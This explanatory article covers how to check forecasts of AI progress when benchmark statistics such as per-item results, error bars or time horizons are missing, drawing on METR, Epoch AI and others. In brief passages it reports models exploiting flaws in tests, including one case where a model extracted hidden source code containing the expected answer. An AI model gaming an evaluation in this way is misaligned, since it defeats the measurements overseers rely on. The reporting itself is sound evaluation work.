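# Checking Forecasts of AI Progress When Benchmark Statistics Are Missing

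## How benchmark trends are used to check forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress usually give a year by the end of which AI models will be able to do a certain kind of work. Analysts check these forecasts against benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to one model after another, so results from different years can be compared. If scores have risen steadily, an analyst can extend the trend to see whether it reaches the forecast level in time. Once the date has passed, the analyst can look up how the models of that time scored.

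Checking a forecast against benchmark trends requires more than the scores themselves. Developers often publish a score as one number, without results for individual questions, the spread between repeated attempts or an error bar. The analyst then has to make assumptions about the missing statistics, and wrong assumptions can lead to the wrong verdict on the forecast.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. A run is one attempt by a model at an item or at the whole set. The per-item results record which items the model passed on each run, and the score is a single number that summarizes them, usually the share of attempts that succeeded.

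The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every run. For tasks that allowed partial credit, the researchers counted a run as a success if it scored above a threshold based on human performance. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so the researchers gave less weight to each task in a large family.

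A score is an estimate, because the model's pass rate would have been slightly different with other items of the same kind or on another day. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. For a pass rate $p$ over $N$ independent attempts, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. If a model attempts 100 items once each and passes 60, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is from about 50% to 70%. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

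Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use the same formula to draw error bars on METR's data, but they also found that the data violate its assumption that attempts are independent. If repeated runs at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model at one task should be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. In the small example, if the model made six runs at each of the 100 items, the formula would use $N = 600$ and give a standard error of 2 points. But if the six runs at an item always agree, the extra 500 runs add no information, and the correct standard error is still 4.9 points.

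### From scores to a common scale

The obvious way to get a trend is to plot each model's percentage score against its release date. Once the best models approach 100%, the plot can show little further progress, and researchers replace the benchmark with a harder one whose percentages are not comparable. Even in the middle of the range, a ten-point gain depends on which items the benchmark contains.

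Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, deals with this by placing test takers and items on one scale. It estimates an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each item together, from the record of who passed what. A simple version, and the one from which Nguyen and Fithian start, is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\theta$$

where $p$ is the chance that a test taker of ability $\alpha$ passes an item of difficulty $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how fast the chance falls as items get harder. (The fraction on the left is the odds of success.) Passing items that most others fail raises a test taker's ability estimate, and an item that only strong test takers pass gets a high difficulty. Two groups can therefore sit different exams and still end up on the same scale, provided the exams share some items or some test takers. The scale has no natural unit, though.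 Stretch it or shift it, adjust the other numbers to match, and the predictions stay the same, so an ability of 1.7 means little to anyone outside the analysis.

METR based its scale on a measure from outside the test, the time a person needs to complete a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) use that time as a proxy for the task's difficulty and predict the model's success from it. In the first version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, they describe this approach as an inversion of item response theory.

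### The time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The prediction comes from a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. If the logarithms are base 2, $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

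Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they have a predicted 80% chance of success, are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. In the formula, this corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.54 and 0.69. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 has a predicted chance of success of 65% on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

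METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long models take to complete them, and that models typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

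To fit the curve, METR needs a length for every task and a record of passes and failures. It gets most of the lengths by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. A single very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. METR relies on expert estimates for tasks with no usable human time, which made up 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed.

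For each model, logistic regression finds the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable, after weighting for task families. An analyst who has only the model's overall score cannot run this regression and must assume a slope and a spread of task lengths to estimate a horizon.

After this step each model is a single point, with a release date and a horizon. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by least squares, so the line has a constant doubling time. On this line, the horizon doubled every 207 days between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in April 2025, which had one of 110 minutes.

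The 95% confidence interval on that doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. It comes from a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to imitate drawing new samples. The researchers randomly drew task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refitted everything. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the doubling time varied.

Turning the trend line into a forecast takes only arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues asked when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, models would reach it in late December 2028. METR's central estimate is mid-2029, about half a year later, because it extends the fitted line rather than starting from o3, which sits above the line. A reader who sees only the headline date would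 not know that the choice of starting point makes this difference. The 80% interval is about two years wide and covers only noise in the data. The researchers attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to how well the tasks represent real work. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 were to continue, they put about half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

Individual forecasters also extrapolate from benchmark trends, but rely more on judgment. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made that January, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around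 40.

METR has meanwhile changed the tasks. The original suite, TH1.0 (March 2025), had 170 tasks. TH1.1 (January 2026) has 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. TH2 (November 2026) adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

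A forecast based on one version of a benchmark can look wrong when checked against another, even if no model has changed. Between TH1.0 and TH1.1, the measured time horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

### What a validator needs

Validating a forecast means comparing it with what researchers later measured. Someone doing this may start by asking whether a new model is better than an old one. Suppose the old model passes 60 of 100 items and the new one passes 70. The standard error of the ten-point gap, calculated from the two scores alone, is 6.7 points. The 95% interval runs from −3 to 23, so the new model might be worse.

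Per-item results can make the comparison more precise. If the new model passed 12 items that the old one failed, failed 2 that the old one passed, and matched it on the other 86, only those 14 differences affect the comparison. The standard error of the gap drops to 3.6 points and the interval narrows to between 3 and 17, so the improvement is clear. The two models' results in this made-up example have a correlation of about 0.7, close to the average of 0.73 that Kwa and colleagues found between the models they tested.

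METR's move to TH1.1 is a real case, though it compares one model on two sets of testing software rather than two models. o3's horizon was 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) on the old software and 78 minutes (interval 39 to 150) on the new. These intervals overlap too much to show a difference, but METR compared the results task by task with a paired t-test and found that o3 had scored significantly higher on the old software.

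It is harder to tell whether the trend has sped up, because that depends on the errors in many points and on how far the points share them. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for models. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for models, every model's horizon will be too long, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar view in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, where allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%.

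Shared errors cancel only if they affect old and new models equally. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, the horizons of older models fell, the horizons of newer models rose, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An analyst who had combined old TH1.0 values with new TH1.1 values might have mistaken part of that change for faster progress.

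Having few data points also limits what a trend can show. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures. For a fourth, the benchmark WeirdML V2, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, which is too little to reliably detect a change in the trend.

A precise trend can still track the wrong thing. A time horizon is meaningful only if success rates fall as tasks get longer, which can be checked from success rates by task length but not from an average score. On METR's software tasks the relation is strong overall, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it nearly vanishes between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI models whatever their length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical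 on METR's plot.

Success rates at each level of difficulty also don't show whether the tasks resemble the work a forecast is about. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

A forecast can also be hard to check because the outcome is measured imprecisely. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with ten months left. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included Cotra's 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile, so the model might already have passed the December forecast. Waiting longer would not have settled the matter under TH1.1, because from May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Kinniment,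 Shetty and colleagues (2026) also described measurement as getting harder in their November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Question | Statistic it needs | What can go wrong with scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Is one model better than another? | Paired per-item results for both models | A real gap disappears inside two wide intervals |
| Has the trend sped up? | The error of each point, and the errors that points share | A change of tasks passes for a change of pace |
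| Does the score measure the intended ability? | Success rates by item difficulty | Equal steps on the plot stand for unequal gains |
| Did the forecast come true? | The measured outcome with its confidence interval | A result that fits several verdicts seems to support one |

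## Finding out which statistics are missing

An analyst checking a forecast should list the missing statistics before calculating anything. By default, statistical software usually drops any AI model with an empty cell, which amounts to assuming that the dropped models resemble the measured ones. The list at least shows the analyst where the check relies on that assumption.

The list should start from the models that the forecast covers. The analyst collects them from developers' release announcements before opening the benchmark's results page, because that page leaves out models that nobody tested. For a forecast about the best models' time horizon, the list should include every model that could have been the best when it came out.

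The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each statistic that the check needs: the 50% and 80% horizons, their confidence intervals, the per-item results and the spread between runs. Each cell holds either a value, with its source, date and benchmark version, or the kind of gap. Writing only "missing" is too vague, because a score without an error bar needs a different substitute from a model that nobody tested. Before recording a gap, the analyst looks for the value in data files, appendices, older versions of the benchmark and tests by other organisations. The table also includes any reason given for the gap, since the reason affects which way the gap biases a trend.

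### Seven kinds of gap

Some benchmarks come without per-item results. METR needed a method that works with less detailed data for *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. Nguyen and Fithian had METR's per-item results for 26 models, so they could recompute the models' horizons without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their estimates did better in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held out of the fit. But even METR's public data lacks some information about the people who attempted the tasks, so ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder ones. That pattern could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data.

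A report can describe individual tasks and still omit the spread between runs. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR's summary does not give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the model solves those tasks reliably or succeeded only once.

A score may also have no confidence interval, as with the 85.7% OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Epoch AI compared this and other developers' scores with its own, it used the standard errors of its own runs. Agreement between runs can't replace a confidence interval, because the interval also has to account for the choice of questions.

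A report may give a time horizon at only one reliability level. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has no 80% figure. An analyst can estimate it from the 50% horizon only by assuming a slope.

Values shown in a plot may also be available in a data file. METR's results page, for example, shows horizons as points on an interactive graph and links to the raw data. Where no such file exists, the analyst has to read the values off the image and record the reading error. If each doubling takes up five millimetres on a logarithmic axis, misreading a point by one millimetre changes the value by about 15%.

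A benchmark can also give a bound instead of a value. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A horizon in that range is better recorded as "about 16 hours or more" than as a single number.

Finally, a statistic may be missing because nobody tested the model. When METR (2026) moved to TH1.1, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. To draw a trend over the whole period, it combined these three models' TH1.0 horizons with TH1.1 horizons for later models. This hybrid trend had the same doubling time as the TH1.0 trend, 196 days, but they agree partly because both include the same three early values.

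A few rows of the finished list might look like this:

| Model | What METR has published | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon of 12 hours, interval 5.3 to 66 | Measured, TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | A result alongside the 16-hour warning | Bound: about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No 80% horizon | One reliability level missing |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A description of results on 38 hard tasks | No horizon, per-item results or spread between runs |
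| GPT-3.5 | A TH1.0 horizon | Never tested on TH1.1 |

### Which models METR has measured

METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations used to assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in.

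METR needs at least one to two weeks to produce a result. It first tests the model on a small set of tasks, then runs it six times on each task in the main set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test, and check that the model had enough resources to do the tasks. An empty cell can therefore mean that METR skipped the model, has not finished the work, or did not trust the result.

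METR (2026) started a time-horizon evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result was hard to trust because it depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

In May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. According to Metavert, all three were still on that list in October. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A list of missing time horizons copied in October is therefore out of date for the newest models.

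A METR evaluation may not include a time horizon either, as Mythos 5 shows. METR also uses different evidence for different models. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Three weeks later, METR (2026) used five tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5.

### How complete the public record is

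Gaps in the data cause more trouble when a forecast needs two statistics for the same model. An analyst needs both a model's METR 50% horizon and an estimate of its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) to test whether capability rises predictably with compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both statistics as of 12 August 2026.

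Which statistics are missing varies with how developers release their models. Of the 27 closed systems, which the public can use only through the developer's service, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon.

| | Compute estimate | No compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon | 7 | 19 |
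| No METR horizon | 36 | 0 |

The last cell is zero because Costa alone selected the sample, and picked systems partly because they had the records that the planned forecast needed. Many real models have neither statistic, so coverage among all releases is probably worse than in the table.

Costa's data has no horizons for open-weight systems, but METR's update log shows that it added several in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. They may be missing because Costa used data from the later TH1.1 suite. An analyst who needs open-weight horizons can look in the older version, but this means mixing two task suites.

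Of the 71 quantitative findings Costa counted in the record, most of them benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's TH1.1 work. Sixteen sources appear, but their shares are so unequal that the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equal sources (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). Because the 52 measurements share tasks, scoring and statistical methods, they can also share errors. Costa attributes the concentration of findings in one source to the lack of other long-running programmes whose results could reveal METR's biases, and does not blame METR for it.

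*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found the same dependence on single sources. It collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of these settings and the outside evaluators' included 17% of them on average.

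### Whether developers' scores are accurate

With so few second reports, an analyst often has to rely on a score from the company that built the model. Epoch AI tested how reliable these scores are for GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it compared the developer's published score with its own for the best-performing model it had tested. It then used the standard error of its own score to check whether chance could explain the gap.

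| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
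| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare and found no sign that developers inflated scores by asking each question many times and counting the most common answer.

However, the test could only have caught fairly large exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a single gap has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. Averaging the gaps across models gives a somewhat more precise estimate. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that came from developers, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1 point, so the data fit anything from no exaggeration to an average of about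 3 points. Even an average of 3 points would matter little to a trend in which scores rise by tens of points.

Epoch AI points out that its comparison covers only one model per developer and one benchmark, and that it would not reveal a bias in Epoch's own testing. Reuel and colleagues found less agreement across a wider range of tests. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported on the same model and metric, 52% contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. However, they didn't allow for chance when applying the threshold. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 3 points, they will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time by chance alone. Differences in settings probably explain some of the rest.

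A forecast check can therefore use a developer's GPQA Diamond score, with a margin of error of a few points. Epoch AI's result can't be extended to tests of long, multi-step tasks, which have fewer outside checks. It also doesn't show whether developers publish all their scores or only the good ones.

### Why values are missing

Missing scores affect a trend differently depending on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Let $Y$ be a model's score, let $X$ be what the analyst can observe about the model, such as its developer and release date, and let $R$ be 1 if the score is published and 0 if it is not.

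- Data are *missing completely at random* if $P(R=1 \mid X, Y)$ is the same for every model. A computer fault that wipes out a few results would do this.
- They are *missing at random* if $P(R=1 \mid X, Y)$ depends only on $X$. Suppose an evaluator skips most open-weight models for lack of time, but chooses which ones to skip without regard to how well they would do. (The name is confusing, since the gaps do follow a pattern.)
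- They are *missing not at random* if $P(R=1 \mid X, Y)$ depends on $Y$ even among models with the same $X$. A developer that runs ten benchmarks and publishes the eight best results creates gaps of this sort.

The published record can rule out the possibility that compute estimates are missing completely at random. Costa argues that whether an estimate is missing depends on access, developer practice and time. The contrast between open and closed systems may be exaggerated, because an open-weight system with neither a compute estimate nor a horizon was unlikely to enter the sample. But Costa chose nearly all the closed systems from those with horizons, whether or not they had compute estimates, and none of the closed systems from 2026 has a compute estimate. If release date and access explained all the gaps, the data would be missing at random, and the usual remedy would be to fill each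 gap using similar models, but the sample contains no similar models with compute estimates for closed systems from 2026.

It is much harder to tell whether developers hold back scores because the scores are bad. Mistral, the only developer in Epoch AI's table without a published score, had the weakest model, which scored almost 16 points below the next lowest in Epoch AI's runs. This is consistent with selective reporting, but the model's age could also explain its low score, since Mistral Large 2407 dates from July 2024 and the other seven models from 2025. Mistral also endorsed the third party's result, which a company trying to hide a score would be unlikely to do.

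A proper test requires an outside evaluator to run the same benchmark on many models, including those whose developers published no score for it. The analyst then compares the two groups, matching models by developer and release date. If the models without published scores do worse, developers are probably withholding low scores. Most of the data for this test don't exist, because 98.2% of pairings have only one reporter.

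Strong results can go missing too. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that could help other developers. A rule like that is most likely to remove the most advanced findings. Strong results can also go missing because a benchmark is too easy, as when a model's time horizon is too long for METR's tasks to measure. An analyst should therefore assume that whether a value is missing can depend on the value itself, and should not assume that missing values are low.

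A made-up trend shows how much this can matter. Suppose the average horizon of new models really doubles every six months, or four times in two years. All scores are available at the start, but half are missing at the end. The analyst compares the average logarithm of the horizons at the two dates.

| Which scores are missing at the end | Apparent doublings in two years | Apparent doubling time |
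|---|---|---|
| A random half | 4, with more noise | 6 months |
| All open-weight models, which are half of the total and one doubling behind closed ones | 4.5 | 5.3 months |
| The weaker half, with the rest averaging one doubling above the overall mean | 5 | 4.8 months |
| The stronger half, with the rest averaging one doubling below the overall mean | 3 | 8 months |

In the open-weight case, the analyst can get the right answer by tracking only closed models, because their scores are complete at both dates. The last two cases have no such remedy, because the analyst can't tell from the published scores how many strong or weak results are missing. The distortion also depends on the pattern of missing results changing over time. If developers had withheld the weaker half at both dates, every average would be one doubling too high, and the doubling time would still be six months.

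A trend that follows only the best models, as METR's does, is less sensitive to missing weak results but more sensitive to missing strong ones. If nobody has measured the best model and the next best has half its time horizon, the measured frontier is one doubling too low. Metavert gives METR's post-2023 doubling time as about 129 days, so this gap could make a correct forecast look about four months too early.

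## Putting an error bar on a score published without one

An analyst who has only a score $p$ and the number of items $n$ can estimate the standard error as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the score is uncertain, for example because the analyst read it off a plot, the standard error is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, since $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, this upper limit is 3.6 points, and a score of 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points.

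Epoch AI's check of developers' scores can be used to test this substitute, because it gives a standard error for each of Epoch AI's own eight scores. For Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the formula is within 0.1 points of the published value. For the other five models it is between 17% and 32% too large, and the largest error is for Mistral Large 2407, where it gives 3.6 points instead of 2.7. This is probably because Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark and averages the results, while the formula describes a single run.

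The formula also assumes that the items are independent draws from a larger pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the benchmark as a random sample from a vast set of possible questions, so the error bar describes the underlying skill and not just performance on those particular questions. A forecast about a kind of work needs this sort of error bar. If items can earn partial credit, the formula usually gives too large a value, because partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

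Even the choice of $n$ can be unclear. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), gives the example of a GPQA Diamond result with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 samples per question. At a score of 85%, the formula gives a standard error of 21 points if $n$ is the number of topics, 2.9 if it is the number of questions and 0.9 if it is the number of answers. The number of questions is the usual choice, but it is right only if questions on the same topic are no more alike than questions on different topics.

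### Scores averaged over several runs

When a developer averages $K$ runs, Miller's formula for the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's long-run pass rate on an item, so $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much items differ in difficulty for this model. $\text{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the run-to-run variance of its results on a single item, averaged over items. For one run of pass-or-fail items, the two parts add up to $p(1-p)$, and extra runs shrink only the second part.

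In Miller's example, the model's pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Running each question six times cuts the total variance by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error therefore never falls below about 58% of its single-run value.

An analyst can't tell from the average score how the variance splits into these parts, but can use the single-run formula as a cautious substitute. How much the formula overstates the error depends on the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated both parts from millions of per-item results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which models fix problems in real software. For it, the companion website *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026) gives a typical standard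 error of 2.2 points for one run and 1.8 for the part that averaging can't remove, so the single-run formula would overstate the standard error there by at most about a fifth.

A published error bar can be too small if it covers only the variation between runs. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, for this reason. With the SWE-bench Verified figures, counting only that variation would give an error bar of about 1.3 points instead of 2.2. An analyst who finds a published error bar still has to check which sources of variation it covers.

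Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial formula predicts, especially for agents (models that work through many steps with tools). They found signs of strong excess variation on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on the agent benchmark Toolathlon. This could happen if, for example, a server fault makes a model fail many items in the same run, so that the items are no longer independent.

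### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail them all, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If each group has $m$ items and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

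With $\rho = 0$ the factor is 1. With $\rho = 1$ it is $\sqrt{m}$, as if each group were a single item.

Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once the calculation allowed for the groups. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

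Miller's calculation needs per-item results, so an analyst without them has to take $\rho$ from somewhere else. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this works. One test used GSM-Symbolic, whose mathematics problems are variants of shared templates. Across repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates. A pilot on separate questions gave a $\rho$ of 0.74, so the factor for groups of ten is about 2.8. Multiplying the simple standard error of 3.4 points by this factor gives 9.4 points, very close to the measured 9.2.

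Qiu also used public results from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. The results of ten randomly chosen earlier systems were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much more a typical other system's score would vary when its tasks came from only a few repositories. This held for two or more repositories, after a correction for the small number of repositories to draw from. Results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well. The prediction is less reliable for any particular system, because $\rho$ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems.

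A borrowed $\rho$ can work better than one measured on the benchmark itself. When 40 tasks came from two repositories, 95% intervals from resampling the repositories contained the true score only 53% of the time, because two repositories give very little information about how repositories differ. Intervals widened with the borrowed $\rho$ contained the true score about 94% of the time.

The method worked poorly for pass@16, which counts an item as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On the most concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples, the widened 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. An analyst should not apply a correction tested on single-attempt scores to a best-of-many score.

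### Few items, or scores near 0% and 100%

If a model passes all 30 items of a small benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero. That is too low, because a model with a true pass rate of 95% would get a perfect score about a fifth of the time. The error comes from the normal approximation, which treats the chance error as a symmetrical bell curve around the observed score.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true pass rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that the true rate would imply. Its limits are

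$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 30 passes out of 30 it runs from 88.6% to 100%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how models respond in a single scenario, uses Wilson intervals for this reason, since many of its counts were 0 or 30 out of 30.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, the plausibility assigned to each pass rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible, the updated distribution after $k$ passes in $n$ items is $\text{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$. For the perfect score, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. Both methods need only the number of passes and the number of items, so an analyst can use them on a published total.

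Researchers disagree about when this extra care is necessary. Miller recommends the normal approximation for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated results on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using known true pass rates, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close.

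Wang nevertheless treats the normal approximation as good enough above about 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works when its assumptions hold, but reply that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough for a given benchmark. The alternatives are as easy to use and do no worse on large benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues also answer two objections to Bayesian methods. The methods need very little computing compared with running the models, and when the researchers deliberately used a prior that didn't match the simulated models, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones.

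For a score in the middle of the range, the normal and Wilson intervals are nearly the same. If a model passes 60 of 100 items, the normal interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6% and the Wilson interval from 50.2% to 69.1%. If it passes 98 of 100, the normal interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%, and the Wilson interval from 93.0% to 99.4%. The best models often score near the top of a benchmark, so the normal approximation does the most harm to a trend in the best scores. Using Wilson intervals throughout has no drawback and avoids having to decide which scores are too extreme for the normal approximation.

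Neither kind of interval accounts for grouped items. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped benchmarks, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed HiBayES, a framework for such data. But fitting such a model requires results for each group, which a published total doesn't provide.

### Borrowing a variance from another benchmark

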